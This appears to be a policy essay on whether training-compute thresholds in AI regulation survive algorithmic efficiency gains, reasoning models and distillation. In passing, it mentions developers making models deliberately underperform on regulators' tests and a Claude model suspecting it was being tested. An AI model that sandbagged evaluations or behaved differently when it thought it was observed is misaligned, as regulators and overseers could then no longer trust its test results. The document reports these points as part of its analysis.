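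Enforcement is harder still when developers keep their methods secret. Suppose the public index shows a ninefold gain but one company has privately achieved a 27-fold gain. It can match a model that originally took 10²⁵ FLOP with 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of the indexed threshold. To detect this, a regulator would need to measure that company's effective compute, and the company would hold most of the evidence. It could choose favourable tests or deliberately make the model do badly on them. Full disclosure, though, might reveal its methods to competitors.

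Companies face fewer of these problems when they measure the effective compute of their own models. Heim and Koessler note that some already use this measure to decide when to pause development and run safety tests. They advise against using it in regulation for now. Secrecy is a good reason for that advice, but it is a weaker objection to an industry-wide index that only informs officials. California's Department of Technology, for instance, could consult such an index before making its yearly recommendation, even if the index were not written into the law.

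### Hooker's critique and the first filter

Sara Hooker, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with 23 others, became a prominent critic of fixed thresholds a year later. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker questioned whether training compute is a good enough proxy for risk and warned that thresholds based on it might soon be obsolete. Hooker's argument includes the efficiency objection but is broader. If the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, a threshold adjusted for better algorithms may still be a poor measure of risk.

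Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of a threshold. It is only a first filter, and tests of the models it picks out should decide which safety measures a developer must take. Tests can't easily replace the filter, partly because failing to find a dangerous ability in a model doesn't show that the model lacks it.

They also argue that the laws mostly work this way already. The American order mainly required companies to report information. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can avoid the extra duties if it presents evidence that the model poses no systemic risk and the Commission agrees.

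This is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold covers harmless models, but a much weaker one to the efficiency objection, which concerns the dangerous models that a threshold misses. A harmless model above the threshold can be exempted after later tests, but nobody tests a model below it. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute may be dangerous, and look partly to other laws to deal with them. They also expect the link between a given threshold and a given risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to react.

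The European Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It must consider criteria including the model's capabilities, its training data and how many people and businesses use it. A capable model trained with an efficient new method could therefore come under the strictest rules without a change to the threshold, provided that the Commission or the panel notices it.

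California's law has no such provision. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations falls outside the law's definition of a frontier model regardless of its capabilities, and the law only encourages the developer to report safety incidents. Because compute alone determines which models California's rules cover, Hooker's criticism applies more strongly there than in the EU.

### Ceilings in a treaty

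People who want to ban large training runs outright cannot use the filter defence. Under a ceiling, the number of operations determines what a developer may do, so the ceiling fails if an efficient method produces a forbidden capability below it. This is why Yudkowsky wanted from the beginning to lower the ceiling over time.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found, included the idea in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The draft limits training compute and restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer, so it would target algorithmic efficiency gains as well as the amount of compute used. Grace had suggested a similar combination in 2022, listing controls on chips alongside limits on publication.

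There is a strong case for a strict treaty to restrict both compute and algorithmic research. Suppose a treaty began with a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP and lowered it threefold each year to keep up with algorithmic progress. After 4.2 years the ceiling would be 10²² FLOP, about what a single A100 can perform in a year at full speed, and inspectors would have to monitor individual chips. A treaty that began at 10²⁶ FLOP would take twice as long to reach that point, but would permit far more capable models until then. If restrictions on research doubled the time it takes for compute requirements to halve, the stricter treaty would also last 8.4 years. However, inspectors would then have to police what researchers discover and tell one another, which is harder to observe than a data center.

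## Evidence from 2024 to 2026 on whether the objection held

Before 2024, estimates of how fast a threshold for language models would go out of date had to use a rate from image recognition. *Algorithmic progress in language models* replaced that rate with an estimate from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. The researchers held constant how well a model predicts text, measured on Wikipedia articles and an older collection of news stories. They took most of the results from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves.

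They started from the scaling law behind Chinchilla, in which prediction error falls as the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D rise. They then assumed that better methods make a model behave as if it were larger and had read more text:

effective N = N × e^(a × years)

effective D = D × e^(b × years)

Fitting the formula to the data gives a and b, which can be restated as doubling times T_N and T_D. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the doubling time T of effective compute is given by

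1/T = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

If effective size doubled every 12 months and effective data every 28, for example, effective compute would double every 8.4 months. The central estimate was also 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 14. The compute needed to reach a given level of prediction therefore fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which later writers usually round to three. Growth in compute still contributed more to the improvement than better methods did.

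The estimate covers only pre-training and assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. The researchers compared about 90 versions of their formula, and some that let the benefit of scale change over time fitted nearly as well. Their data were therefore not enough to determine whether the savings depend on scale, a question that later became important.

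### From predicting text to passing tests

Regulators care more about what a model can do than about how well it predicts Wikipedia. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built something close to the standard basket of tests that Heim and Koessler had imagined. They put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale by assuming that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through others that did. They related capability to training compute as follows:

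capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute when the method stays the same, and b is the quality of the method. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with several sizes trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

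This figure is very uncertain, with estimates ranging from no improvement to 50-fold a year. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, because a small change in it changes the result a lot. The first two Llama generations imply a fall of four- or fivefold a year, and the third implies 20-fold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the third but had no strong reason to leave it out.

They also tracked the models with the best methods, whether or not those models were the most capable, and found a ninefold annual gain. Someone drafting a threshold needs to know the least compute that produces a given capability, and this measure comes closer to that.

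Barnett cites a range of threefold to 60-fold a year. The top of the range is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's estimate.

| What researchers held constant | Fall in required compute per year | Time to a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of text, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 28 months |
| Combined test scores, most capable models | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Combined test scores, most efficient models | 9-fold | 13 months |
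| Capability, including gains from later rounds of training | 16-fold to 60-fold | 10 to 7 months |

The highest rate, 60-fold a year, can't have lasted long for any one capability. Suppose a capability first took 10²⁵ FLOP to train at the end of 2022. At threefold a year, it would take 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP four years later. At 60-fold, it would take 7.7 × 10¹⁷, which is only about three times what AlexNet needed and which a single A100 at full speed could do in 41 minutes. Nobody trains a model comparable to the leaders of early 2023 with so little compute. A rate near 60-fold may hold for the first year or so after a capability appears, when developers are still finding the easy efficiency gains. Even at sixfold a year, one A100 could do the run in under ten months, so that rate may also be hard to sustain.

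### Savings that grow with scale

The sharpest challenge to these rates came in November 2025, when Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues published *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They reverted one feature of a small transformer at a time to an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. For most features, the increase was less than a factor of two.

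The savings from the features also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings gave a predicted 21.7-fold saving in compute for a modern transformer over an LSTM, the kind of network that many language researchers used before 2017, but the measured saving was 7.9-fold. The total was still less than 100-fold after including published estimates for improvements the experiments didn't cover, such as better training data.

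Gundlach and colleagues then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, and the gap widened as the models improved. At an easy target the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and at a harder one 29 times less. Extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023, gave three factors:

- 352 from replacing LSTMs with transformers,
- 3.7 from the Chinchilla rule for balancing a model's size against its data,
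- 2.6 from everything else they counted.

These gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, which implies a rate of 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88 percent of the total.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the figure of 352 far beyond the scale of their experiments. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model of that size takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly 100,000 times less than the scale for which they give the figure. They acknowledge that the exact multipliers are sensitive to the slope of the LSTM curve, and that more careful tuning might have improved the LSTMs. They ran no experiments on training data. The 2024 estimate is also 6.5 times their total.

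If they are broadly right, a past halving time is a poor guide for anyone drafting a threshold now. Part of the measured progress came from developers training larger models with an existing method, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with size. In one of their examples, a series of increasingly large models with the same modern design improves by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. When officials chose 10²⁶ operations in 2023, their baseline already included the gains from the transformer and from the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind had published the year before.

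A constant halving time also becomes less plausible. Suppose a new method reduces the compute requirement tenfold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and this factor halves with each tenfold decrease in scale. The first such method lowers the requirement to 10²⁴ FLOP, so a second reduces it only fivefold, and a third only about threefold. Together they reduce the requirement about 150-fold, compared with 1,000-fold if the saving were constant.

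This does not mean progress stopped in 2023. Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate relies largely on models released after both big changes. But some of those models got their scores through new kinds of training that Gundlach and colleagues left out.

### How small is a small developer?

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large computing budgets have gained more from better algorithms than those with small ones. They estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have improved efficiency only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to Moore's law. This seems to ease the concern that small developers could build a dangerous model while staying under a compute threshold.

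It is less reassuring once the scale is converted into money. An A100 can perform 10¹⁶ operations in about half a minute. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, $10,000 buys about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of more than 3,000-fold at that scale, and nearly every developer a regulator might worry about works at or above it.

The finding matters more for the long-run fear that someone will train a dangerous model on a single graphics card. If savings shrink as the compute requirement falls, the requirement will take longer to reach that level than a steady halving suggests. A start-up with 10²⁴ FLOP has far more compute than a single card can practically supply. It would gain less from the next scale-dependent method than a company with 10²⁶ FLOP, but it could still gain enough to reach a capability that the threshold was supposed to cover.

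### Frontier models below the American threshold

Kaplan's disclosure in December 2026 is the most direct test so far, because it concerns the leading models themselves. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations, and some had advanced the frontier. 机器之心's Chinese-language article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many used far less. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that the figure includes training after pre-training.

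California's law counts those rounds, but even with them included, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall outside the state's definition of a frontier model. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The European threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, so a model can use considerably less compute than the American laws specify and still exceed it. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has called since June 2026 for the threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10²⁵.

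When the American order appeared in October 2023, its threshold of 10²⁶ operations was aimed at future models. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2026 would be equivalent to one of 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP using 2023 methods. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the equivalent is about 10²⁸ FLOP. At either rate, the resulting model would be far beyond what the order was written to cover, yet its training run would fall below the threshold.

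Writers before 2023 mostly expected thresholds to fail because weaker developers would catch up with old capabilities using less compute. In this case, a leading company's new models were under the threshold at release. This weakens the case for thresholds as a first filter more than catch-up would, because that case assumes that the most capable models have the largest training runs. According to 机器之心, Kaplan expects the problem to grow as AI makes research more productive, and thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run.

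The disclosure is limited evidence, in part because of the word "most". Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on LessWrong, guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, perhaps three times as much. California's law covers any company with at least one model above the threshold, so it may well cover Anthropic, but it would not cover a rival that only made models below the threshold.

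Nesov also disputed backslashN's fear that agreements based on verifying compute are already hopeless. If Fable took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 2026 methods cut the compute needed to a third, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, far more than anyone could easily hide. These numbers are guesses, but the reasoning is sound. Monitoring compute can still be useful even if a threshold is set too high.

### Did progress speed up in 2026?

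Two weeks before Kaplan's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist published the prediction error of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki wanted AI companies to adopt this measure as part of shared safety standards. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast had assumed slow algorithmic progress, analysed the figures with colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the errors of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The error fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

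Under the usual scaling laws, steady growth in compute reduces error by less and less over time. A steeper fall in error therefore suggests much faster growth in compute, better methods, or both. A curve of error against time can't separate these causes, so it can't be used to estimate a new halving time.

Another, more mundane explanation comes from gw (2026), who argues in the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused compute available. That resembles the hardware overhang that Dafoe described in 2018. Anthropic's figures offer some support for gw's explanation. By 机器之心's numbers, Anthropic's error fell by about 0.020 a year from March 2023 to April 2026, and at a rate of 0.043 a year from April to November, even counting its best unreleased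 model. The two companies test on different text, so only the change within each is comparable, but Anthropic's rate doubled while OpenAI's rose sevenfold, which suggests that much of the jump was peculiar to OpenAI.

Whatever the cause, a threshold that fell by a fixed percentage each year would have lagged behind OpenAI's models in 2026.

### Reasoning, longer thinking and distillation

Efficient pre-training is only one reason capability has become less closely tied to training compute. The other reasons need to be considered separately, because lowering a threshold helps with only some of them.

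Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards the attempts that succeed. This happens after pre-training and barely changes how well the underlying model predicts text. 机器之心 gives both measures for several OpenAI models, with capability on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests:

| Model | Prediction error after pre-training | Capability score |
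|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the best of the four models at predicting text but the second worst on the tests. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets OpenAI's curve as showing that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pre-training.

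According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. The index uses the method of Ho and colleagues, who found the same break in their own data, so the two findings are not independent. In their simulations with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38 percent of the time. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked at four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three.

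A threshold that counts every stage of training, as the Californian and European ones do, at least includes the compute used for reinforcement learning. If this training produces more capability per operation than pre-training did, it has the same effect as any other efficiency gain, and the threshold needs to be lower. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

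Pachocki's proposed limit on prediction error doesn't go out of date when pre-training becomes more efficient, because the error already reflects the better method. But it would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also worries that a limit on pre-training alone would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Anthropic suspects is the riskier way to make a model capable. In Anthropic's tests of four recent Claude models, the larger ones misbehaved less. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and the largest model was also the most likely to suspect that it was being tested.

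Reasoning models do better on hard problems when they can use more compute while running, so the same trained model may be harmless with a little compute and dangerous with a lot. A threshold on training compute can't account for this difference, however low it is set. Barnett treats this as a separate way for governments to lose control, and thinks it might force them to monitor the use of models as well as their training. He adds that if dangerous results require a lot of compute, they may be possible only in large data centres that governments would already be watching.

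In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability in a short training run. The student's own training compute therefore greatly understates the compute needed to produce its capability. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of efficiency for this reason. Nesov speculates that one of Anthropic's models learned partly from a larger one. If this was common, some of the models below 10²⁶ FLOP depended on a run above that level, which makes them weaker evidence that a company could do without such runs.

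A law could add the teacher model's training compute to the student's when one company trains both. This is much harder when an outsider trains the student on outputs collected from someone else's model and may not know how much compute the teacher took.

The governance writers of 2018 to 2022 raised none of these three problems in their passages on compute. Hwang came nearest in 2018, when he observed that developers can use extra compute in place of data. These writers would have understood the objection to be about the compute needed to train a model to a given level. Reinforcement learning can be fitted into that version, since it changes how much training a capability takes, but compute at the time of use can't, because the capability is no longer fixed when training ends. Distillation makes the count itself misleading, because most of the compute is counted in another model's total.

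### Where the compute went

AI companies still need compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that compute and related infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, that quarter's spending would have paid for about 140 such runs. Much of the spending goes toward serving customers, and the final training run of any one model is now a small fraction of a leading company's compute.

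Kaplan makes the same distinction. He considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies use it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. But the link between a model's capability and the size of its own training run has weakened. Shahar Avin suggested in 2021 that an organisation should face more checks the more compute it had access to. That approach would have covered Anthropic regardless of how much compute its individual models took to train.

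Algorithmic research may itself depend on compute, in which case a cap on compute would also slow the efficiency gains that make the cap less effective. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), an earlier paper by Barnett, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. Barnett found that about half would still have been possible under either of two strict caps, one equal to the total compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and the other limiting researchers to eight H100s, the Nvidia chips that followed the A100. He concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

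Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, think that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, might substantially slow algorithmic progress. If the largest gains appear only at scale, researchers with limited compute can't use them and may not notice them, because a method that greatly improves a large run can look ordinary in a small one.

The two positions are compatible, because half of the innovations could account for nearly all of the efficiency gain or hardly any of it. A cap at GPT-2's level would have had different effects on the two large innovations that Gundlach and colleagues identify. It would have permitted the smaller version of the original transformer, which took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, hundreds of times less than GPT-2. The Chinchilla research involved training over 400 models and then one with as much compute as Gopher, which the cap would have ruled out. Barnett also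 found that the compute used for the more demanding innovations was doubling every year, so a fixed cap would rule out more of them over time.

A strict cap might therefore slow algorithmic progress, but is unlikely to stop it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments would also have to restrict some AI research to hold AI back for more than a few months. He also sees a danger in models that can do such research themselves. Training one might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a copy can run on a cluster of only a few. Once such models exist, they could produce rapid algorithmic progress even if a government prevented every further large training run.
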